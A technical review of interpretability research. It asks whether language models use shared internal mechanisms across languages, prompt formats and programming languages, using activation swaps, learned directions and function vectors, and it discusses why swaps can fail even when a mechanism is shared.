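The probes were also less accurate in languages that differ more from the rest, and no better than chance in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic. Directions learned in those four languages therefore can't show whether other languages share them.

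The regression by Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues reduces both problems by giving each language its own average as a source and as a target. However, it still counts Spanish–Romanian and Portuguese–Romanian as separate evidence, although Spanish and Portuguese are very similar. Rahbar's result makes the small p-values less convincing, but it doesn't refute the gradient, because it comes from steering rather than swaps and from a single layer of one model.

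The researchers also searched mGPT, the only one of the four models with public training data, for "hub" languages, which have strong transfer in both directions.

| Correlation | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Filler-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength as a source and as a target | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Hub score and similarity to the other languages | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hub score and amount of training data | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

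Each correlation is based on only 7 to 13 languages, and the researchers call the results suggestive. With seven languages, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.96. The hubs also add little to what the regression shows, because if transfer weakens with distance, a language close to most others will have strong transfer in both directions on average.

### Translated words

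Because the sentences are close translations of each other, the direction might separate the words "is" and "are" rather than singular and plural in general. If the model represents translations similarly, the same direction would also separate "è" from "sono" in Italian. The model would then share representations of some words across languages, but not necessarily a variable for number.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues discuss this possibility and give two replies. The first comes from the control that used correct continuations absent from training. For English agreement, they replaced "is" and "are" with "has" and "have". The table shows the number of combinations of model and position, out of 12, in which transfer between languages still significantly exceeded the two main controls.

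| Phenomenon | Above other phenomena | Above unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Filler-gap | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Pronoun gender | not tested | not tested |

This is a good reply for number agreement, since a direction that only separated "is" from "are" should not affect "has" and "have". Pronoun gender has no suitable alternatives to "he" and "she", so a direction for gender could still be one that only separates those two words.

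The filler-gap result is weak where the control matters most. In five of the seven languages, the continuation that signals a gap is a full stop, so a direction that only makes a full stop more likely would work in all five without any shared grammar or translation. The researchers attribute the lack of significance to the small number of languages and to their normalisation of the scores, which they say made the differences look smaller. The first reason is plausible, but the second is less convincing because the normalisation shrinks the control scores too.

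The researchers' second reply is that a direction based on translations should work about equally well whatever the grammatical distance between the languages. But a model may also represent translations more similarly in related languages, especially if the words look alike. The researchers' own correlations show that languages with similar grammar tend to share more related words and tokens. A direction based on translations could therefore produce much the same gradient with grammatical distance.

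### Shared heads and new vocabulary

Kumon and Yanaka question whether directions like these reveal a mechanism, because different heads can write similar vectors to the residual stream. They therefore swapped the outputs of individual heads and MLPs in Pythia and Gemma 3 models, a method that requires no training.

In Pythia 1B, attention heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9 were important in all the filler-gap constructions and in 20 sentences from a corpus of real text. The control sentences about capitals showed a different pattern. Amplifying the three heads' outputs improved or maintained the model's accuracy on nearly all the filler-gap tests in a grammar benchmark. It also helped with some other long-distance dependencies, so the heads may have a more general function.

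The results differed for "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context. "No student has ever" is fine, but "The student has ever" is not. The researchers tested eight such contexts, including negation, conditionals and superlatives, and found no single mechanism. For example, information reached the end of the sentence in earlier layers with "No", and the most important components differed between conditionals and superlatives.

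Each of these swaps stayed within one construction, so they show which components matter in each construction but not whether the constructions use the same signal. For filler-gap sentences, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald found that directions transfer between constructions, which is evidence that the signal is shared. For "any" and "ever", different components could still write a common signal, as in the two-writer model.

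The objection about components applies fully to the study of fifteen languages. That study intervened only in the residual stream, so it would give the same results for a two-writer model.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* provides some of the missing evidence by swapping the outputs of individual heads within each of 29 languages, using prompts that require the model to conjugate a verb. Largely the same heads mattered across languages whose verbs change with the subject. Languages that leave the verb unchanged, such as Chinese, were less similar to this group. English resembled the group more closely in the third person singular, where it adds an "-s", than elsewhere. Heads that were important in two languages also tended to attend to the same parts of the prompt in both. Like the overlap scores, these comparisons don't test whether the heads write the same signal across languages.

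Kumon and Yanaka's other objection is that a learned direction may depend on the training vocabulary. They base this on a comparison between DAS and ordinary swaps. They trained DAS on some filler-gap constructions and tested it on another, first with the same vocabulary and then with entirely different words and a new sentence template. Only the ordinary swaps gave similar results on both test sets. Even with familiar words, DAS found weaker effects than ordinary swaps for attention outputs, especially in the early and middle layers, so a researcher using only DAS would have placed too much of the mechanism in the later layers.

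A direction in these models has about 2,000 adjustable numbers, and researchers often train it on only a few hundred examples. It can therefore fit features of particular nouns or verbs that happen to help, or work through a hidden pathway. This risk grows with the size of the subspace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used DAS to look for the digit carried in addition, and the learned subspaces covered about half of 4,096 dimensions. On 64 new pairs, the swap worked once in one version of the model and eight times in another. The subspaces may have overfitted, or the model may not store the carried digit in a usable form there.

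Transfer between languages is a test of overfitting. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) argues similarly that a direction that merely fits its training data would not be expected to transfer between types of problem. A direction trained only on English can't depend on the exact Italian words in the test. But the Italian sentences are translations of the English ones, so a direction that depends on the meaning of "man" or "cabinet" might still work with "uomo" or the Italian word for a similar piece of furniture.

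The control with new continuations doesn't rule this out, because it changes "is" and "are" but keeps the sentences before them. For number agreement, it resolves the concern about output words but not the one about input words and templates. A stricter test would train a direction on one set of English nouns, then apply it to Italian sentences with a different structure and nouns that aren't translations of the English ones.

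### Interpreting partial transfer

If a model used exactly the same direction for English and Italian, a direction learned from English should work as well in Italian as one learned from Italian. If the model used completely separate mechanisms for the two languages, the English direction should do no better in Italian than the controls. Most results fall in between, and part of the shortfall may come from how researchers measure transfer.

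For their comparisons with the controls, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues divided each score by the direction's score in its own language. This can make complete transfer look partial. Suppose an English direction scores 10 in English and 5 in Bulgarian, a ratio of 0.5. If the best Bulgarian direction also scores only 5 in Bulgarian, perhaps because the model is less confident about Bulgarian verbs, the English direction has transferred completely. The right comparison is with the score of the target language's own direction. The regression avoids this problem because it uses undivided scores and allows for differences between target languages.

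Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, report the scores needed for this comparison. They trained directions for questions and topicalization in a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age twelve.

| Tested on | Direction from the same construction | Direction from the other construction | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 7.82 | 74% |
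| Topicalization | 9.79 | 6.21 | 63% |

By the paper's rule of thumb, scores of 3 to 6 indicate a moderate effect and scores above 8 a strong one. The paper suggests "shared, yet item-sensitive mechanisms" in its abstract, but concludes that the model learns representations specific to items and constructions instead of a single general one. Both descriptions fit the average of 74%, because the direction might work fully for some sentences and not at all for others, or it might have a weaker effect on every sentence because the two constructions use directions at an angle to each other. Scores for individual sentences would help distinguish these cases.

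A loss of effect also has to be compared with the loss from changes that should not matter. In the 2025 study, switching from "who" to "what" reduced the effect at the verb more than moving to a new construction did. If every loss counted as evidence of a separate mechanism, we would have to conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for people and things within a single construction. For languages, a better test is to compare the loss from moving from English to Italian with the loss from moving to new nouns within English. If the first is no larger, there is little reason to treat the language as the boundary between two mechanisms.

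Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald point out that there is no agreement on how consistent a behaviour must be to count as following a rule, and that grammatical categories may be fuzzy in people too. Partial transfer might sometimes reflect a real difference between the languages. English distinguishes only singular and plural, while Arabic also has a dual for exactly two. A model could use the same direction to separate singular from plural in both languages and still need something else to choose the Arabic dual.

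## Swapping between prompt formats

Turning an open question into a multiple-choice one changes the task as well as the wording, because the model now has to compare the options and reply with a letter. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the two formats in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They found that the activations that represent a task look almost unrelated in the two formats, yet some of them still work when inserted into a prompt in the other format.

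### Function vectors

The prompts in this study teach a task through examples. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", the model should continue with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. To find the attention heads that supply the task to the rest of the model, the researchers patched one head at a time:

1. Run the model on many prompts with proper examples and average each head's output at the last token.
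2. Corrupt a prompt by pairing its answers with unrelated words, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →".
3. Run the corrupted prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of "dirty" rises.
4. Average this rise over many prompts and rank the heads by it.

The function vector is then the sum of the highest-ranked heads' average outputs. Todd and co-workers introduced this method in 2024. The prompts in step 1 have different answers, so the averages retain little about any single answer and mostly reflect what the prompts have in common, including the task and the format.

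The study covers seven concepts.

| Concept | Example |
|---|---|
| Antonym | hot → cold |
| Synonym | big → large |
| Category | apple → fruit |
| Cause and effect | rain → wet |
| Translation | house → maison |
| Past tense | run → ran |
| Plural | cat → cats |

Each concept appears in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French, and English multiple choice with four lettered options. There are 50 prompts for each concept in each format, or 1,050 in total. The researchers ran them on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

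Function vectors depended heavily on the format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts with the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90. Between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity close to 0. The vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word itself instead of a letter, so the answer letters don't explain the difference.

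### Concept vectors

The researchers also looked for heads that represent a concept similarly in every format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then checked whether pairs with the same concept were more similar than other pairs. They summed the outputs of the heads that did best on this test to get a concept vector. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, although some trace of the format remained.

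Function vectors and concept vectors come from heads in similar layers, but mostly from different heads. In all four models, the top five heads for one did not overlap with the top five for the other, and the top 20 shared between zero and four heads. The lists overlap more further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two lists of 100 heads shared 28, whereas two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 10.

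Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B ranked among the top ten for all three formats, so they were good candidates for a shared mechanism. Their outputs grouped by concept within the multiple-choice format, but their outputs for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were again nearly orthogonal. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that these heads represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" and contain no format-independent concept that a linear method could read.

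That conclusion is too strong, because a large format component can hide a shared concept. Suppose each output is the sum of a format vector of length 3 and a concept vector of length 1, all at right angles to each other. For the same concept $C$ in two formats $F_1$ and $F_2$, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{(F_1 + C)\cdot(F_2 + C)}{|F_1 + C|\,|F_2 + C|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.1$$

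For two different concepts in the same format, it is 0.9. These values resemble the reported ones, even though both formats use the same vector for the concept. Subtracting each format's average over all seven concepts before comparing the outputs would remove the format vector and show that the concept vectors match.

### Swaps between the formats

In a further experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers averaged an attention head's output over uncorrupted prompts in one format and inserted the average into a corrupted prompt in another. The table shows the largest average rise in the probability of the correct answer from any single head, and how many of the five most effective heads were also among the top five function-vector heads.

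| Source format | Base format | Largest average effect | Function-vector heads in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, open-ended | English, open-ended | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English, open-ended | 0.23 | 3 |
| English, open-ended | French, open-ended | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | French, open-ended | 0.12 | 4 |
| English, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

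None of the top concept-vector heads was among the five most effective heads in any row.

Swapping one head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the correct English word by 23 percentage points (an effect of 0.23). This suggests that the later layers can at least partly use one format's representation in place of the other's, even though the two representations differ when compared by similarity. The reverse swap added only 2 points.

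One explanation is that the model uses a single mechanism but encodes the task differently in each format. The same heads would supply the task in every format. The layers that choose a word could use the multiple-choice encoding, but the layers that choose a letter could not use the open-ended one. Head 18 in layer 31 gives this explanation some support, since it was among the top five heads for swaps both within and between formats.

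The model might instead have several mechanisms. Six of the ten most important heads for multiple choice were not in the top ten for either open-ended format. The 23 points would be hard to explain if the mechanisms were completely separate, unless the inserted output carries a generic signal, such as "answer with a related word". The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't use source prompts with a different concept. If multiple-choice prompts about synonyms also made "dirty" more likely, the swap would not have transferred the concept of an antonym.

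The asymmetry could also come from the measurement. The researchers drew the wrong options at random from other answers to the same task. In one example, the options for "spherical" are "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy". A model can pick "flat" because it is the only word related to shape, without knowing that the task is to find opposites. Corrupting the examples would then lower accuracy only slightly, leaving little for any swap to restore. The table has no swaps between two multiple-choice prompts, so we can't tell how far 0.02 falls below the within-condition ceiling.

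The results hint that the base format matters in this way. The multiple-choice source had 56% of the effect of the French source with an English base, and 55% of the effect of the English source with a French base. Its relative effect therefore looks stable, while all the effects are roughly half as large with a French base as with an English one. The difference between 0.41 and 0.22 may reflect how easily a swap can improve the model's answers in each language more than it reflects what the French and English states contain.

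These explanations could each be partly right, but they predict different results for experiments that would be fairly easy to run.

| Explanation | Experiment | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism with format-dependent codes | Learn a conversion between the formats from six concepts, then use it in swaps for the seventh | Swaps improve in both directions |
| Several mechanisms | Disable the heads that matter only for multiple choice, and try the same conversion | Only multiple-choice accuracy falls, and the conversion doesn't help |
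| Measurement effect | Swap between multiple-choice prompts, then repeat all the swaps with more plausible wrong options | The first effect is also close to 0.02, and the effects grow with the harder options |

### Vectors that bring their format with them

The researchers also added the vectors to a prompt with two competing tasks. The prompt gives three examples of antonyms, then two of English-to-French translation, and ends with a new word. When that word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without an added vector gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector, multiplied by 10, at the last token. The table shows which continuations gained the most probability, in percentage points.

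| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore transferred both the antonym task and the language. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French words almost as strongly, so the language part seems to be a general signal to answer in a foreign language. The effect was clear in the two larger models and negligible in the smaller ones.

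The strength of the intervention might explain why steering produced the bracket even though the swap from multiple choice into open-ended English succeeded. The swap replaced the output of one head at its normal strength, while the steering experiment added the outputs of five heads at ten times their strength. If the format component is much larger than the concept component, such a large multiple could make the format component dominate. Subtracting the format's average from the added outputs would test this.

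Concept vectors gave more consistent results, and the output language also matched the base prompt. In a test with Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English antonyms made the Spanish antonym more likely, as the shared-mechanism hypothesis predicts.

However, concept vectors had very little effect on prompts without examples, whereas function vectors worked on them. Concept vectors seem to strengthen a concept that is already in the prompt, and may be unable to introduce a new one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might identify the task while the function-vector heads carry it out, or that the concept-vector heads might be a backup circuit. Either way, a researcher who looked only for similar activations would have picked heads that have little effect on the model's answers.

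### Instructions and examples

A prompt can also state the task directly, as in "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended function vectors to such instructions and tested them on about 50 simple tasks. They had a large model write the instructions. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced each instruction with text of similar length and probability: random tokens, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task.

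When the researchers added the resulting vectors to prompts with neither instructions nor examples, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the instruction vectors and example vectors came mostly from different heads. The 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B (an overlap score of 0.21) and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.11). Two random sets of 20 heads in the 8B model would share fewer than one on average.

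The researchers then built mixed vectors, choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and taking their outputs from the other. All the mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones. In most tests, heads chosen with instructions and given outputs from examples worked better than heads chosen with examples and given outputs from instructions. The researchers infer that following instructions relies on heads that also play a minor role in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples contribute less to following instructions.

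This test, like cross-task faithfulness, transfers only a list of components between conditions. Different heads could therefore still write the same code, as in the two-writer model. In the few heads that mattered for both kinds of prompt, the outputs became more similar in later layers, which would fit a partly shared code.

One experiment came closer to a swap between conditions. The researchers added instruction vectors to prompts with ten wrongly labelled examples, and the vectors performed poorly. But this test was harder for instruction vectors than for example vectors, because the researchers had selected the example heads for their ability to correct such prompts and had selected the instruction heads on prompts without misleading examples.

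Davidson and colleagues also found that adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, and took this as evidence that the two contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. Their method didn't find a common representation, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove none exists.

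### Ten examples and one example

Two prompts can also differ only in how many examples they give. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* studies this with patterns of three arbitrary words. In the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp, river, lamp", and in the ABB rule it repeats the second. The paper proposes a circuit with three groups of attention heads. Abstraction heads represent each word's role in the pattern, induction heads predict the next role, and retrieval heads fetch the word with that role.

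The swaps took the outputs of these heads on a prompt with ten examples and inserted them into a prompt with only the last of those examples. In Gemma 2 2B, swapping all three groups raised accuracy from 17% to 88% for ABA and from 57% to 93% for ABB. The table gives the accuracy on prompts with one example, in percent.

| Model and rule | No swap | All three groups | Induction heads only | Induction heads, source with other words | Random heads |
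|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ABA | 16.5 | 87.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ABB | 57.0 | 93.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ABA | 59.5 | 94.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ABB | 66.5 | 97.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B, ABA | 27.0 | 95.5 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B, ABB | 55.0 | 97.0 | 86.0 | 68.5 | 59.5 |

The highest scores are the easiest to explain as copying, because the source and the base have the same correct answer. Swapping only the retrieval heads, which carry the word itself, raised Gemma's ABA accuracy to 67%. The paper argues that pure copying would have raised it to 99%, the model's accuracy with ten examples. This doesn't rule out copying, since a swap could copy the answer imperfectly.

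Sources with different words from the base are more informative, because copying their answer would give a word that doesn't belong in the base. The model has to combine the source's rule with the base's words. In Llama, these sources worked as well as matching ones. For the ABA rule, they kept 69% of the improvement in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, which suggests that the induction heads in these two models carry some information about the particular words as well as the rule. The paper reports this control only for the induction heads, so the control doesn't cover the 88% and 93% from swapping all three groups.

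The source and the base also follow the same rule in these swaps, so a generic signal to continue the pattern might contribute to the result. A second experiment rules this out as a full explanation. Its base contains two words and no examples, so it favours neither rule. After a swap of induction and retrieval heads from an ABA source, Gemma repeated the first word in 56% of cases, compared with 1% without a swap. After a swap from an ABB source, it repeated the second word in 73% of cases, compared with 8% without a swap.

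Function vectors work through the same circuit. Adding a strongly scaled ABA vector to prompts without examples raised Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 86%. Disabling the induction heads reduced this to 65%, and disabling the retrieval heads reduced it to 13%. For ABB, disabling the induction heads made no difference. The vector can therefore largely replace the induction heads, but turning the rule into a word still depends on the retrieval heads.

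This is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than there is for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. But the two prompts also differ much less here. Both use the same layout and require the same kind of answer, and the task is little more than copying the right word.

### Edits from other programming languages

Christensen and colleagues tested more conditions by asking models to write the same function in ten programming languages: Python, JavaScript, C, C++, Ruby, Java, Go, Rust, OCaml and Haskell. To change the function, they used difference edits estimated without the base prompt's language, a method they call leave-one-context-out estimation. An edit counted as successful only if the resulting program passed six tests in the requested language.

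The researchers edited the model's stored state at a closing instruction that all the prompts share, such as "Return only the code". Attention heads can read this state while the model writes the program. The test is less demanding than one might expect from the number of languages, because the prompts describe the function in English. "Write a function in Rust that returns the sum of the digits" and its Java counterpart differ by one word. For a Java prompt, leaving out Java therefore removes the language's name from the edit, but the model still reads the same task description.

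Two further experiments used prompts that differed more from each other. In one, the researchers estimated a modification, such as squaring each digit before combining the digits, from one set of prompts, then applied it to 160 new cases per model with a different basic function, language and wording. In the other, the source prompt showed a program in one language, while the base prompt contained no program and asked for another language. The researchers copied the state at the closing instruction from the source prompt to the base prompt.

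| Model | Modification from other functions, languages and wordings | State from one program in another language |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 13B | 111 of 160 (69%) | 307 of 307 (100%) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 88 of 160 (55%) | 173 of 177 (98%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 71 of 160 (44%) | 248 of 260 (95%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48 of 160 (30%) | 263 of 282 (93%) |

The controls, which included random edits and the wrong modification, never produced the intended function. Some failures still showed part of the effect. RWKV-7, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of accessing earlier tokens directly, failed 49 times, but 48 of the resulting programs contained a visible attempt at the modification.

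For the three transformers, the rates in the last column include only states that still produced a correct program in their own prompt after the researchers stopped the model from rereading the example. The rates are therefore roughly the success in the other prompt as a share of the success in the state's own prompt. A state that works in its own prompt nearly always works in the other one. But only 177 of 360 combinations passed this filter in Qwen, so the 98% leaves out about half of them.

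Copying the source program's text doesn't explain the transformers' success. When the source program and the request were in the same language, each of the three transformers produced between 18 and 32 correct programs out of 40, of which at most one was identical to the source. RWKV-7, however, reproduced the source in 35 of 40 cases.

Averaging states over programming languages worked well for ordinary functions but sometimes failed for invented ones. One invented function adds 1 to each digit before summing the digits. In Gemma 4 31B, states from single programs produced this function in 42 of 50 cases, but the average state left out the added 1s and produced a plain sum of digits in all ten languages. Averaging over human languages had improved the translation of common nouns, but those nouns may be more like the familiar digit sum than the invented function.

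The edits also succeeded less often when the prompts used to estimate them described the function in different words, although paraphrasing had barely changed the circuits of models that grade texts. The same components might carry slightly different signals for different wordings.

To see when a reusable state develops, Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences with eight "languages" and three "functions". In a model that could look back only seven positions, edits from the other languages raised the estimated probability that the model gave to the intended function from 0.01 to 0.94. Edits from the base's own language did no better, also reaching 0.94. In a second model, which could look back over the whole sequence and predicted the next token about equally well, the same edits left the probability at 0.33, the value for a random guess among three functions.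 This model could retrieve the function from the earlier text, so it did not have to carry the function forward to the edited positions.

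## Why a swap can fail although the mechanism is shared

A swap can fail because the model doesn't need to carry the shared variable at the chosen position, as in the small transformer that could attend to the whole sequence. A swap can also miss a shared mechanism because the two prompts differ, other parts of the model counteract the swap, or the model performs poorly in one condition.

### An offset between conditions

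Under the additive assumption, suppose that the first coordinate holds the subject's number and that French adds an offset of (0, 3).

| Subject | English state | French state |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | (−1, 0) | (−1, 3) |
| Plural | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |

One reader serves both languages. It adds the two coordinates, subtracts 3 if the other words in the sentence are French, and selects a plural verb if the result is above 0:

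$$r = s_1 + s_2 - 3\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 in a French sentence and 0 in an English one. In ordinary sentences, $r$ is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural subjects in both languages. The model therefore uses the same code for number and the same reader, and it gets the language of the verb from the other words.

Swapping the whole state from a French sentence into an English one also transfers the 3, which nothing in the English sentence subtracts. A swap in the other direction removes the 3 from the French sentence, but the reader still subtracts 3.

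| Base | Source | Whole-state swap | Swap with corrected offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| English singular | French plural | 4: "are" | 1: "are" |
| English singular | French singular | 2: "are" | −1: "is" |
| French singular | English plural | −2: "est" | 1: "sont" |
| French singular | English singular | −4: "est" | −1: "est" |

Swaps into English produce "are" whether the source is singular or plural, which wrongly suggests a generic signal. Swaps into French never change the verb, which wrongly suggests that the mechanisms are separate.

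The last column corrects the offset by subtracting the average French state and adding the average English one:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{source}} - \bar h_{\text{French}} + \bar h_{\text{English}}$$

With equal numbers of singulars and plurals, the average is (0, 3) for French and (0, 0) for English, so the French plural becomes (1, 0), which is the English plural. The difference edit described earlier also avoids the problem. The French plural minus the French singular is (2, 0), and adding this to the English singular gives (1, 0).

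Real models have offsets of this kind. According to *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022), the states for different languages occupy similar subspaces after each language's mean is subtracted. Shifting states from one language's mean to another's made the models predict words in the second language, so the offset affects the output.

Repeating a failed swap with this correction shows whether the offset caused the failure. But the averages must come from prompts with the same content. If all the French prompts had plural subjects, their average would be (1, 3), and subtracting it would remove the number along with the language. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) avoids this by averaging over translations of the same texts. It then averages the results across languages to separate language from content. Even then, an average can only correct an offset that is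 roughly the same for every prompt.

### Interaction with the rest of the model

In the example, replacing the English singular state with the French one changes the verb in an English sentence but not in a French sentence, so the effect of the replacement depends on the words around it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) presents a general theory of this dependence.

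They divide the model into the component that the researcher swaps and its bypass, which is everything that carries information from the prompt to later layers around that component. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer. Let $m_0$ and $b_0$ be the outputs of the component and the bypass on one prompt, and $m_1$ and $b_1$ their outputs on another. Two ordinary runs and two swaps, one in each direction, then give four values of the model's score $Y$. The interaction is

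$$I = \left[Y(m_1,b_1)-Y(m_0,b_1)\right]-\left[Y(m_1,b_0)-Y(m_0,b_0)\right]$$

Both brackets give the effect of the same change in the component, the first with the bypass from one prompt and the second with the bypass from the other. If the effect doesn't depend on the rest of the model, the interaction is zero.

A simple function shows how the interaction grows:

$$Y = m + 0.5\,mb$$

When $b$ is 0, raising $m$ from 0 to 1 raises $Y$ by 1. When $b$ is 0.1, the same change raises $Y$ by 1.05, so the interaction is 0.05. When $b$ is 2, it raises $Y$ by 2, so the interaction is 1.0. When $b$ is −2, it has no effect on $Y$, and a researcher would record a failed swap even though the component changed by the same amount as in the other cases.

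The slope of $Y$ with respect to $m$ is $1 + 0.5b$. If $b$ changes by $\Delta b$, the slope changes by $0.5\,\Delta b$, and over a change of $\Delta m$ this adds up to

$$I = 0.5\,\Delta m\,\Delta b$$

The factor 0.5 measures the curvature of $Y$, or how quickly its slope changes. In a transformer the curvature varies from place to place, but its largest value $K$ over the region spanned by the four runs gives an upper bound:

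$$|I| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,K$$

Here $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component and its bypass between the two prompts. If everything after the component is linear, $K$ is zero and a swap has the same effect in any context. A sharp threshold, like the one in the French example, has very high curvature.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested every attention head in both directions and ranked the heads by their effects. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings in GPT-2 Small.

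| Task | Difference between the two prompts | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word is singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Completing a span of years | The ending of the first year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | All names are new, and none occurs twice | 0.509 |

In larger models, agreement fell to 0.15 for the indirect-object task with new names (GPT-2 Medium) and to 0.10 for the span of years (GPT-2 XL).

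The effect of swapping head 9 in layer 9, which copies the correct name to the output, depends on the direction of the swap. Inserting the head's output from an ordinary prompt into a prompt with new names raises the correct name's lead over the competing name by 2.58, which ranks the head first of 144. The reverse swap lowers the lead in the ordinary prompt by only 0.29, which ranks it twelfth.

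The researchers did not test swaps between languages or formats, so applying their result to them is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. Even their more distant indirect-object prompts share a template, whereas a translation changes almost every word and a multiple-choice version also changes the kind of answer. The more two conditions differ, the larger the interaction can be, and the weaker a failed swap is as evidence that the mechanisms differ. This could explain why open-ended states have a weak effect in multiple-choice prompts.

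But the bound only limits how large the interaction can be, so a large distance doesn't guarantee a large interaction. Dumas and colleagues inserted German states into French prompts without correction, and the model still translated the inserted concept. The wording of the prompts is also an imperfect guide to distance. The prompts about years differ only in two digits, yet the rankings agree far less than they do for subject-verb agreement. The size of the interaction depends on how much the activations change and how sharply later layers respond.

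Researchers can measure the interaction between languages by running all four combinations, if they use a common score, such as the total for "are" and "sont" minus the total for "is" and "est". They can also repeat the swap between more similar languages or formats. If activations from Spanish prompts work in Portuguese but not in English, the distance between Spanish and English may be part of the problem. An intermediate format is a question that lists the options but asks for the answer in words.

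### Missing or conflicting information in the base

Some heads have an effect only when the base prompt contains something specific. To complete "Anna and Paul sat down, and Paul passed the salt to" with "Anna", the model has to detect that "Paul" occurs twice, and head 5 in layer 5 is one of the heads involved. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced this head's output in such sentences, the correct name's lead fell by 1.08. Inserting its output into sentences with three different names raised the lead by only 0.02, because there was no repeated name for the rest of the mechanism to use.

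Making the two prompts more similar doesn't necessarily solve this. If the names only trade places, both prompts have a repeated name in the same position. The heads that detect the repetition produce nearly the same output in each, so swapping those outputs has little effect in either direction. The two prompts should differ in the variable under study, but each should contain everything the mechanism needs.

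A swap can also fail because the base prompt lacks an element that the other prompt has. Spanish often leaves out the subject, as in "Están cerca de la puerta" ("They are near the door"), so there is no subject noun whose state could be replaced with one from English. Similarly, an open question has no lettered options, so a state that encodes "option B" has nothing to refer to. To check for this problem, one can add the missing element to the base prompt without changing its answer, for example by writing out the Spanish subject, and then repeat the swap.

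A base prompt can also contain information that contradicts the inserted state. In "La clé près de l'armoire", both the article and the noun show that the subject is singular. If a researcher replaces only the state at "clé" with one from an English plural noun, later layers can still get the singular from "La". English "the" is the same in the singular and the plural, so it doesn't contradict a French plural state inserted at "key". Swaps could therefore succeed from French to English and fail from English to French. Replacing the states at both "La" and "clé" would show whether the article caused the failure.

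*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* reports such a conflict in Qwen2.5 7B. A function vector for a comparison task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task unspecified. On prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite, the success rate was 0% with or without the vector. The vector evidently carries usable information, so testing it only on the explicit prompts would have been misleading. Repeating a failed swap on a neutral prompt is a simple way to find such cases.

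### Backup heads and counterweights

A swap can also fail because other parts of the model compensate for the change. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, found that other attention heads copied the correct name after the researchers disabled the main heads that do this. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole attention layers during factual recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds this compensation across model families and sizes, although it is usually incomplete.

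The compensation can be large. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 Small, and the correct name's lead of 2.57 changed by only 0.28. Removing eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

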